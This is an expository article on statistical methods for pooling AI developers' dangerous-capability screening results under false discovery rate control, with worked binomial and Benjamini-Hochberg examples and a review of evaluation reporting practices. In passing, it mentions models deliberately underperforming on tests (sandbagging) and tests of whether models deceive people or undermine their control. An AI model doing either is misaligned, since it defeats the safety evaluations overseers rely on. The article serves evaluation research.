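# Pooling dangerous-capability screening results across AI developers under false discovery rate control

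## Capability screening, p-values and the false discovery rate

Dangerous-capability screening means running many tests on an AI model to see which hazardous abilities deserve closer study. The companies that build the most capable models do this before release, each with its own tests, and they keep much of the detail private. Anyone who runs enough tests will get some alarming results by chance. Under the usual corrections, how strong one result must be depends on all the others, which makes them hard to apply when another company holds some of the results. In *On Large-Scale Multiple Testing Over Networks*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2022) proposed a method in which each party sends two numbers to a coordinator, receives one number back, and ends up close to the result of a single joint analysis. They wrote with sensor networks in mind, not AI companies.

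### What developers test for, and what they keep private

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, covers three main domains: autonomous AI research, sophisticated cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. An automated benchmark of science questions is quick to run, but a trial in which novices work through part of a simulated weapons project, some with the model's help and some without, takes far more time and money. Developers therefore tend to use the cheaper tests to decide which models need the expensive ones.

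OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates a test battery (the full set of capability tests that one developer runs on a model). For biology, OpenAI ran four tests of whether the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and set a threshold for each. One test has 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The model scored 55.78%, above the threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Another test asks for corrections to 108 faulty laboratory protocols, and the model scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. The model exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, though in one case only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI treated the model as having the capability as a precaution. On four harder tests, meant to detect help for experts designing new threats, the model exceeded none of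 the thresholds.

Other verdicts are less certain. Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model below the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several developers have warned that their evaluations could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities.

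Developers publish only some of their results of this kind. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's safety framework, mentions private tests based on workflows that lead to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that company reports often omit even basic details of method. Some of the secrecy is commercial, but there are also better reasons for it. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI institutes, notes that questions about making weapons can themselves be dangerous, and that a record of successful attacks on a model would show other attackers what to do. Public questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which makes them much less useful as tests.

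The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by audience. Headline findings can be public, while detailed analysis of results should stay within trusted networks, which may include other developers. Specific vulnerabilities and private datasets should hardly be shared at all. A list of statistical results for every named test would show which hazardous tasks a model does best, so it presumably belongs in one of the restricted tiers.

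### Null hypotheses, false flags and missed capabilities

A test score estimates a model's ability from a sample of questions. In an example from the AAIMES guidance, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and its success rate on similar questions could plausibly lie anywhere from 74% to 89%. A model that scores slightly above a threshold may therefore have a real ability slightly below it.

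Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, here that the model's ability on a given test is at or below a set threshold. They then compute a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. OpenAI compares its scores with thresholds directly, so converting them to p-values takes a further calculation. A p-value of 0.01 means that a model without the ability would score this well at most one time in a hundred. It does not mean the model has a 1% chance of lacking the ability, because that chance also depends on how common such abilities are.

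If the p-value falls at or below a chosen cut-off, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and raises a flag. A false flag is a flag on a test whose null hypothesis is true. A missed capability occurs when the model exceeds the threshold but the tester raises no flag. Lowering the cut-off reduces false flags but increases missed capabilities, and reducing both requires more testing.

The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers screening for dangerous capabilities may prefer to send too many models on for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing. This is a reason to set a lenient cut-off, but only within limits, since every false flag takes up the time of the same few virologists and security researchers.

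### Many tests, and some flags by luck

When the null hypothesis is true, a test yields a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If a developer runs 200 tests and the model lacks the ability in 180 of them, a cut-off of 0.05 should produce up to 180 × 0.05 = 9 false flags on average. Even if all 20 real capabilities are also flagged, about 9 of the 29 flags, or 31%, could be false, and the developer can't tell from the list which ones they are.

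The older remedy is to control the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of raising any false flag at all. Write V for the number of false flags in the whole battery. Then

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of at least one false flag at or below a chosen level α by dividing α by the number of tests, m, and flagging only p-values at or below α/m. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/m chance of producing a false flag, and there are at most m of them, so these chances add up to at most α. This works however the tests depend on one another. But the cut-off can be very low. With 200 tests and α = 0.1, the correction flags only p-values of 0.0005 or less, and will often miss a real but moderate capability.

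Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that many investigators do not need so strict a guarantee. One of their examples was screening, such as a search through many chemicals for possible drugs. A few false leads do little harm there because a second round of testing will weed them out; the trouble starts when false leads make up too large a fraction of the whole and burden that second round. So they proposed to control the fraction. With R for the total number of flags, the false discovery rate is

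FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the whole exercise. (A "discovery" in statistics is a rejected null hypothesis, here a flag.) Taking the larger of R and 1 in the denominator makes the ratio zero when there are no flags.

The two error rates are equal if every null hypothesis is true. Every flag is then false, so the ratio is 1 whenever a flag appears, and its average is the probability that at least one appears. A procedure that holds the FDR at 0.1 will therefore raise any flags in at most 10% of screenings of a model with none of the tested capabilities. When there are real capabilities to find, the FDR is usually lower than the FWER, and a procedure that controls only the FDR can use a higher cut-off.

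The FDR is an average over many screenings, so the share of false flags in any one screening can be higher or lower. Every flag may be true in one screening, while a third of them may be false in the next. Controlling the FDR also doesn't limit missed capabilities, since a developer that never flagged anything would have an FDR of zero.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by hand

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure finds a cut-off that keeps the FDR at or below α. It has four steps.

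1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i its own limit, i × α/m.
3. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag every test from rank 1 to rank k. If no p-value meets its limit, flag nothing.

This example uses ten invented p-values and α = 0.1, which the statistician Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* describes as a popular level. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits rise in steps of 0.01, while Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.1/10 = 0.01 for every test.

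| Rank | p-value | BH limit | Within limit? | Bonferroni | BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | flag | flag |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes | flag | flag |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | – | flag |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.04 | yes | – | flag |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.05 | no | – | flag |
| 6 | 0.057 | 0.06 | yes | – | flag |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.07 | no | – | – |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.08 | no | – | – |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no | – | – |
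| 10 | 0.87 | 0.10 | no | – | – |

Bonferroni flags two tests and BH flags six. BH flags the fifth test even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the procedure flags every test up to the largest rank that passes, which is the sixth.

There is a simple reason why the rule works. A cut-off of 0.06 applied to ten true null hypotheses would let through at most 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 false flags on average. The procedure has raised six flags, and 0.6 out of 6 is 10%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that BH amounts to choosing the cut-off that yields the most flags while this estimate stays at or below α. They also proved that the guarantee holds for independent tests, whatever the number of real effects among them. (It survives some kinds of dependence too, but not all.)

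The estimate is pessimistic because it treats all ten null hypotheses as true. Efron's chapter gives the exact FDR for independent tests as α multiplied by the null share, the proportion of tests whose null hypothesis is true. At α = 0.1, the FDR is 0.09 for a battery with a null share of 0.9 and 0.05 for one with a null share of 0.5. These figures assume that p-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model well below a threshold will tend to produce larger p-values, which lowers the FDR further.

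The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure can detect considerably more effects than stricter methods. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of heart-attack treatments at a level of 0.05. Bonferroni detected three effects and BH detected four, the additional one being a reduction in deaths. In a study of 6,033 genes that Efron discusses, BH at level 0.1 flagged 28 genes, compared with 9 for a procedure that, like Bonferroni, controls the FWER. More flags are an improvement only if enough of them are correct, but BH seems the better choice for a first screening.

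### One analysis or several

Unlike Bonferroni's cut-off, which depends only on the number of tests, the BH cut-off also depends on the other p-values. If the sixth p-value in the table had been 0.061 instead of 0.057, it would have exceeded its limit, and the largest passing rank would have been the fourth. The fifth test would then have lost its flag even though its own p-value had not changed.

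This matters once the tests belong to different companies. Suppose developer X has the p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.057, and developer Y has 0.052, 0.14, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.87. If each runs BH alone at α = 0.1, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. X flags all five of its tests, including the one at 0.057, while Y flags none, even though its result of 0.052 is stronger. A joint analysis applies one cut-off to both developers and flags both results.

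That may not always be desirable. Little else stands out in Y's battery, so its 0.052 is more likely to be luck than a similar result from X. The case for a joint analysis is that equal evidence leads to an equal response at every company, and that one stated error rate covers all the flags together. Separate analyses do not always keep the overall FDR at the stated rate. Pournaderi and Xiang prove that they keep it at or below α as the number of tests grows without limit, provided that at least one party has something to find. But if three developers have models with none of the capabilities, their tests are independent, and each has a 10% chance of raising a false flag, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Every flag would be false, so the overall FDR would also be about 27%, whereas a joint analysis would hold it to 10%.

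The obvious way to run a joint analysis is to put all the p-values in one list, but developers guard this kind of detail. Can several developers get the result of a joint BH analysis without showing each other their p-values?

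## From an evaluation score to a hypothesis test

Developers can pool p-values only if they have some, and most capability evaluations end in a score. Suppose a developer gives its model 20 independent tasks from a hazardous domain, and decides that the capability deserves closer study if the model can solve more than 20% of tasks like these. The model solves nine. The exact binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve nine or more:

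p = P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(20 − k), summed from k = 9 to k = 20, which is about 0.01.

X is the number of successes, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20. The null hypothesis covers every success rate up to 20%. Nine or more successes are less likely at lower rates, so the calculation at 20% gives the largest p-value the null hypothesis allows. Eight successes would give a p-value of 0.032 and seven would give 0.087, so with a cut-off of 0.05 the developer raises a flag at eight or more successes.

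Computing the p-value is simple, but the developer must first make several choices, and different choices can produce very different p-values from the same model's answers.

### Thresholds, trials and elicitation

The threshold is hard to set because the test usually measures the harm only indirectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that capability thresholds may be fairly abstract. Nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but a developer can check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test about synthesising a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still advised Google DeepMind to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable.

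Where a number exists, it often comes from human performance. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. That is a threshold for the score, whereas a hypothesis test needs one for the underlying ability. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true ability of 60% will score below 60 nearly half the time. To conclude at the 5% level that the ability is below 60%, the developer would need a score of 51 or lower. The developer also has to choose the threshold before it sees the score, since otherwise it could pick one that gives the p-value it wants. (Two developers' thresholds need not mean the same thing either, which matters once they pool results.)

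The developer must also decide what counts as one trial. Suppose it runs each of the 20 tasks ten times, and the model solves the same nine tasks every time and never solves the others. If the developer counts each attempt as a trial, it gets 90 successes out of 200 and a p-value far below one in a billion. But it has still tested only 20 tasks, so as evidence about tasks of this kind, the result is nine out of 20, with a p-value of 0.01. There may be fewer than 20 independent trials if the model tends to solve or fail related tasks together.

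Repeated attempts are the right unit when the question is how reliably a model does one particular thing. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, one model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs of the same task, so a single run would probably have shown no damage. Even after eight runs of a task without damage, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate extended up to 37%.

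The distinction is easy to miss when a human expert does the testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial would require starting again with a different expert or from a different first prompt. Kaur writes about the rate of harmful outputs rather than capability scores, but the same binomial arithmetic applies.

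A score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the state of the safety filters. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives hand-picked examples of how large the effect can be. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised the success rate of Meta's model from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind changed its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so a threshold of 20% means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the model gets.

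Weak elicitation usually lowers scores, so it hides capabilities and seldom creates false flags. A flag therefore remains good evidence even if the developer made little effort, while a low score might reflect either a lack of capability or a lack of effort. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a reference model known to have the capability, so that the developer can measure how often its procedure detects it. If a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, then one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it would succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model too, a failure lowers those odds by only a third. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but almost never report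 the measured rate.

Grading can also cause errors in the other direction. Developers often have a second AI model grade open-ended answers. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that statistical tests on these raw grades produce too many false positives. On many measures of agreement between the AI grader and human graders, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. On a pass-or-fail test, for example, a grader that wrongly passes one in ten failed answers raises a true success rate of 20% to an apparent 28%, and adding more tasks makes a false flag more likely. Arawjo recommends having humans grade a sample of the answers, so that the developer can estimate the AI grader's bias and correct for it. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

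### Showing that a capability is present, or absent

With nine successes out of 20, the developer can claim that the model's ability exceeds the 20% threshold. To claim that the ability is below the threshold, the developer needs to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the ability is at or above 20%. The p-value for that test is the probability of getting the observed number of successes or fewer if the true rate were 20%. The table shows both p-values for the 20 tasks.

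| Successes out of 20 | p-value for "above 20%" | p-value for "below 20%" | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.012 | below |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.069 | none |
| 4 | 0.589 | 0.630 | none |
| 7 | 0.087 | 0.968 | none |
| 8 | 0.032 | 0.990 | above |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.997 | above |

Anything from one to seven successes supports neither claim, so an unflagged test is not evidence of safety. For example, a model that solves six tasks gets no flag, but the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 51%, more than double the threshold. The first column of p-values also shows that a model far below a threshold tends to produce p-values close to 1, which will cause problems for estimates of the null share.

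A test's power is the probability that it raises a flag when the capability is present. A model with a true success rate of 40%, twice the threshold, needs eight successes to be flagged at a cut-off of 0.05, and it gets them 58% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.01 it needs nine, and the power falls to 40%. At 0.0005, the Bonferroni cut-off for 200 tests with α = 0.1, it needs twelve, and the power is about 6%. A small test with a strict correction will therefore miss nearly every capability of this size. By the usual approximation, the developer would need about 54 tasks for 95% power at a cut-off of 0.05.

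Showing that a model lacks a capability takes many trials when even a rare success would be dangerous, for instance because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the developer wants to show that the success rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the probability of n failures in a row is at most 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299, where it is 0.0495. The developer therefore needs 299 independent trials without a success, or 473 in total if exactly one succeeds. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials without a success. A popular set of 520 harmful prompts is much too small for this. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still get a clean result on it 59% of the time.

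*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) builds its method around this opposite null hypothesis. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue that current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely provides rigorous evidence that it can't. Besides exact tests, they offer a sequential procedure. After each trial, the tester updates a ratio that compares how well two candidate success rates explain the results so far, and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

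For testing several capabilities together, they provide corrections based on Bonferroni and on the Simes test, which uses the same rising limits as the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. These corrections require more trials. A developer that wants to clear a model of 200 capabilities, with at most a 5% chance of clearing any of them wrongly, needs 826 clean trials per capability under Bonferroni, instead of the 299 needed without a correction.

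Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluations. Several widely cited evaluations that reported negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. This can easily happen because a model with a 1% success rate will fail 20 trials in a row 82% of the time.

Negative results are still useful evidence. Kaur shows that 520 prompts with no harmful output are stronger evidence about a harm rate of 1% than a single harmful output would be. The single harmful output is stronger evidence only for rates below about 0.13%. But this calculation assumes that the developer elicited the model's full ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants arguments from negative results to include evidence against sandbagging and poor elicitation, and thinks confidence in them should fall as results approach the threshold. *The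 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that today's tests generally cannot show that a model lacks a particular harmful capability.

### What model reports disclose

To compute these p-values, an outsider needs the number of trials and successes, the threshold and the testing conditions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts before drawing up STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a report should include, among other things, the number of questions and runs, a measure of uncertainty, the model version and a description of the elicitation. It should also explain which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the developer fixed them in advance. Developers can withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body that vouches for those details.

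In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation, another eight were met only partially, and seven were not met in any report. No report contained full details of elicitation or specified concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Counting criteria met at least partially, the highest-scoring evaluation in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the highest-scoring one in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

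One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. All three developers used versions of the same virology test. OpenAI used a version with a single correct choice per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran it in its recommended form, which requires a model to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling, and no p-value computed from them would have revealed the difference between the two models.

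Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and one biased toward good reporting, since Reed and colleagues chose companies with unusually detailed documentation. They had the impression that reporting had improved over time, but newer audits are not very encouraging. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Even exact counts can leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

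The largest audit covers general benchmarks rather than dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, likewise found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because they depend on internal testing software. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

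Outside testers sometimes disclose more about how they ran their tests. SecureBio, for example, reported testing two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026, with the biological content filter switched off.

These gaps are only a limited obstacle to a joint analysis, because each developer knows its own trial counts and would compute its own p-values. However, the other participants could not check whether a developer had counted tasks or attempts, or how hard it had tried to elicit the capability.

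### Is the false discovery rate the right error to limit?

Benjamini and Hochberg's case for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) in screening assumes that a flag leads only to further study, which will rule out false positives.

A flag can have consequences beyond further study. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing suite of automated evaluations alongside expert-led "deep dives", which is consistent with an inexpensive first screen. But the internal group that reviews the evidence can recommend stronger protections as well as further evaluation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of companies' policies by an evaluation organisation, found that companies commit to measures against theft and misuse when a model approaches a threshold. A false flag could therefore delay a release or restrict legitimate biologists'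 use of the model. One flag will rarely cause either outcome by itself when there are many, but it might when there are few.

It is less safe to assume that follow-up studies will separate true flags from false ones. For biology, the natural follow-up is an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of this general kind. Four gave no sample size, and two of the others had only eight and ten participants per group. In one Anthropic study, people drafting plans to acquire bioweapons scored 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4 as without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Follow-up studies with so little power will lead to true flags being dismissed along with false ones.

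Limiting the share of false flags also makes most sense when every flag costs about the same to follow up, but automated tests are far cheaper to repeat than human trials. If 10% of the flags are false and those happen to be the biological ones, following them up could use most of the budget.

Critics can also object that the FDR limits the less important error. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that enables a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold improvement, and recruiting enough people to detect it with 95% power at a significance level of 0.05. Corrections for multiple tests should be lenient, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and researchers should report the raw p-values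 next to the corrected ones. If a result is not significant, they should run an equivalence test instead of claiming no difference. An equivalence test sets an upper and a lower bound in advance and tries to reject two hypotheses, that the effect is above the upper bound and that it is below the lower one. For a dangerous capability only the upper bound matters much, so the test needed is the same kind as the one that required 299 clean trials.

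BH fits the advice to be lenient, but that advice doesn't imply a level of 10%. Kaur's rule for releasing a model weighs the harm of a miss against the harm of a needless delay, and the same reasoning can be applied to flags. If missing a capability is 100 times as bad as one needless follow-up, then a follow-up is worthwhile whenever the chance that the capability is real exceeds about 1%. A list drawn up this way might consist mostly of false flags. In practice a developer wouldn't have enough virologists to follow up on them all, so a level of 10% seems to reflect capacity more than safety. This is an objection to the customary level more than to the FDR itself, since a developer can run BH at 20% or 30%. Running more trials per test would also reduce missed capabilities without adding false flags.

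Acting on a single flag is a harder problem, because the FDR describes the whole list and some flags on it are more trustworthy than others. In the earlier table of ten p-values, BH flagged one test at 0.001 and another at 0.057, and the second is far more likely to be due to luck. An official who hears only about the second can't assume that it has a 10% chance of being false. Pooling makes this worse, because another company's strong results can raise the cut-off enough to produce the flag. A developer that would restrict a model because of one flag should first repeat that test with a fixed cut-off for that test alone. The repeat should use new tasks, because the model may have been flagged partly through luck on the original ones.

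A developer also has to decide about one round, not the average of many. If each flag independently has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least 20% of the flags are false is 26% with ten flags but only 0.2% with 100. This favours pooling, because a longer joint list makes the average a better guide to any one round, but only if the errors are independent. If several developers use the same lenient AI grader, their false flags will tend to occur together.

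## The one-shot method: one count and one proportion from each developer

The simplest way to keep p-values private is for each developer to run the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on its own results at level α. Anyone who wants a joint list can then combine the flagged results. This is sometimes good enough, but the false discovery rate (FDR) of the combined list can be well above α.

### When separate analyses go wrong

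*Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a small example in which ten sites each test one true null hypothesis at a cut-off of 0.05. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This is also the joint FDR, because any flag would be false.

The same thing happens, less visibly, when each site runs BH on a longer list. Pournaderi simulated a network with two large sites that each ran 1,000 tests, about 30% of which had real effects. He then added up to 600 quiet sites, each with 20 tests and no real effects. Every site ran BH at a level of 0.2. The joint FDR was 0.14 without quiet sites, passed 0.2 at around 150 of them, and reached 0.33 at 600. Each quiet site has a 20% chance of raising at least one flag, so 600 of them add at least 120 false flags on average, while the number of real effects stays at about 600.

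This is consistent with the theorem of Pournaderi and Xiang that separate BH analyses control the joint FDR as the number of tests grows. The share of false flags on the combined list is a weighted average of the sites' own shares, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If a site has many tests and something to find, its own share settles close to a fixed value of at most α. If all sites are like this, the combined share must settle at or below α too. A quiet site's share never settles, because it is 0% in most rounds and 100% in the others. One such site has little effect on the combined share when the other sites are large and raise hundreds of flags. The theorem assumes that the number of sites stays fixed as the tests multiply, so the effect of any quiet sites eventually becomes negligible, but the simulation had hundreds of them.

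Efron (2008) reaches a similar view in *Simultaneous inference* by a different argument. Splitting a list in two and applying Bonferroni at level α to each half roughly doubles the chance of at least one false flag. The FDR is a rate, so controlling it in each half usually controls it at the same level for the whole list, except when the expected number of flags is very small. Efron suggests estimating the FDR only at cut-offs with about ten or more expected flags, to keep the estimate's typical error to around 30%.

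Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so false positives will not accumulate as they did in the simulation. For these companies, separate analyses are most likely to fail when each developer's models have few or no dangerous capabilities, as in the earlier example of three developers whose models had none.

Sites can also keep the joint FDR at or below α by running BH at levels that add up to α, because the joint share of false flags is never more than the sum of the sites' own shares. A site with m_i of the m tests can use the level α × m_i/m, so the only outside information it needs is the total test count. In Pournaderi's simulation, this kept the joint FDR at 0.07 or less. The power (here the average share of real effects flagged) was 0.85 without quiet sites but fell to 0.58 with 600 of them, because much of α went to the quiet sites. Dividing α equally among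 the sites gave power below 0.15.

### Deriving a common cut-off

Pournaderi and Xiang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Multiple Testing for Large-Scale Inference*, had the more ambitious goal of getting every site to use the cut-off that BH would choose if all the p-values were in one list. Their method, proportion-matching, starts from a simple model of where p-values come from.

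Let r_i be developer i's null share, the proportion of its tests whose null hypothesis is true. P-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fraction t of them fall at or below any value t. P-values from real capabilities tend to be small. Write F(t) for the fraction of those at or below t, and assume for now that F is the same at every developer, although nobody knows what it is. The fraction of all of developer i's p-values at or below t is then

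G_i(t) = r_i t + (1 − r_i) F(t).

The BH procedure looks for the largest cut-off t at which the observed fraction of p-values at or below t is at least t/α. This is the rule of rising limits in another form: the p-value at rank k out of m meets its limit if it is at or below kα/m. With more and more tests, the observed fraction approaches G(t). Genovese and Wasserman (2002), in *Operating characteristics and extensions of the false discovery rate procedure*, studied what happens to BH in this limit, and under suitable conditions the cut-off settles at a fixed value τ, the largest solution of

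r τ + (1 − r) F(τ) = τ/α.

Moving the null hypotheses to the right-hand side and dividing by 1 − r gives

F(τ) = β τ, where β = (1/α − r)/(1 − r).

Pournaderi and Xiang call β the slope because the cut-off τ is the point where the curve F(t) meets a straight line of slope β through the origin. At this cut-off, a test of a real capability is β times as likely to produce a flag as a test whose null hypothesis is true.

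The null share and the level α affect the cut-off only through β. Two developers with the same F and the same β will therefore arrive at the same cut-off, even if their null shares are very different. So each developer can run BH on its own p-values and still get the joint cut-off, as long as it adjusts its level until its own slope equals the joint one. Setting (1/α_i − r_i)/(1 − r_i) equal to β and solving for the local level α_i gives

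α_i = 1/((1 − r_i) β + r_i).

In practice the exchange has three steps.

1. Each developer estimates its null share and sends the estimate to the coordinator, together with its number of tests.
2. The coordinator averages the null shares, weighted by the numbers of tests, computes β from the average and the agreed α, and sends β to everyone.
3. Each developer computes its local level α_i and runs BH on its own p-values at that level.

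With only one developer, the local level equals α and the method is ordinary BH. Instead of the proportion, a developer can send its estimated number of true null hypotheses, rounded to a whole number. Pournaderi and Xiang count 2⌈log₂ m_i⌉ bits for the two numbers it sends, which is 16 bits for a developer with 200 tests.

### Storey's estimator of the null share

A developer doesn't know which of its null hypotheses are true, so it has to estimate the proportion from the p-values. The most common way comes from Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*. Large p-values come mostly from true null hypotheses, and p-values from true null hypotheses are spread evenly. The number of large p-values therefore indicates how many true null hypotheses there are altogether. For a chosen value λ, the estimate is

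r̂ = (number of p-values above λ)/((1 − λ) m),

with 1 as the maximum. Suppose that a developer has run 200 tests and 90 of the p-values are above 0.5. If half of the p-values from true null hypotheses lie above 0.5, there should be about 180 true null hypotheses, and the estimated null share is 90/(0.5 × 200) = 0.9. Storey used λ = 0.5 in his numerical study, and Pournaderi and Xiang did the same in theirs.

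Some real capabilities will also produce p-values above λ, for instance because the test was small or the model had an unlucky run. These push the estimate up. With unlimited data it approaches

r + (1 − r)(1 − F(λ))/(1 − λ),

which is never below the true null share r. Raising λ usually makes this error smaller, but it leaves fewer p-values to count. A developer with 40 tests and 20 true null hypotheses expects ten p-values above 0.5 from them. Chance typically moves that number by about two, and the estimate by about 0.11.

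Storey introduced the estimator for a different purpose, to run BH at a higher level. Storey showed that because the actual FDR of BH is only α times the null share r, a developer who knows r can run BH at level α/r and still have an FDR of α. In their simulations, Pournaderi and Xiang used the estimator for both purposes by raising the joint target to α/r̂ before computing the slope.

They also describe a spacing estimator, which finds the stretch between 0 and 1 where the p-values are sparsest. Few real capabilities should produce p-values there, so the density of p-values in that stretch approximates the null share. Storey's estimator approaches the true null share as the data grow only if real capabilities never produce p-values above λ. The spacing estimator does so for many common one-sided tests, but it can converge more slowly.

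### What the equivalence theorem promises

Pournaderi and Xiang prove that proportion-matching reaches the same FDR and the same power as a joint BH analysis as the total number of tests m goes to infinity. Several conditions have to hold:

- The number of developers stays fixed, and each one's number of tests grows in proportion to the total.
- The p-values are independent draws from the mixture described above, with F the same everywhere.
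- The estimates of the null shares converge to the true values, which are all below one (the formula for the local level breaks down at one).
- F is smooth around the joint cut-off τ and crosses the line of slope β there without merely touching it.
- The joint cut-off τ is above zero.

The condition on F is the least plausible one for capability tests, because it requires real capabilities to stand out equally clearly in every developer's test battery. Pournaderi and Xiang also derive bounds on the error when this condition fails.

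The last condition is that the target level α is not too low for the strength of the evidence. If it is, the power of BH falls to zero as more tests of the same kind are run, which *On the performance of FDR control* (2007) calls a criticality phenomenon. In the terms used by *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (2010), the curve of p-values and the straight line then cross only at zero. Suppose that real capabilities are never more than 25 times as likely as true null hypotheses to give a p-value below any cut-off. If the line's slope β is 45, no positive cut-off satisfies F(τ) = βτ, and the procedure raises almost no flags. A joint analysis would fail in the same way, so this is a limit of BH itself.

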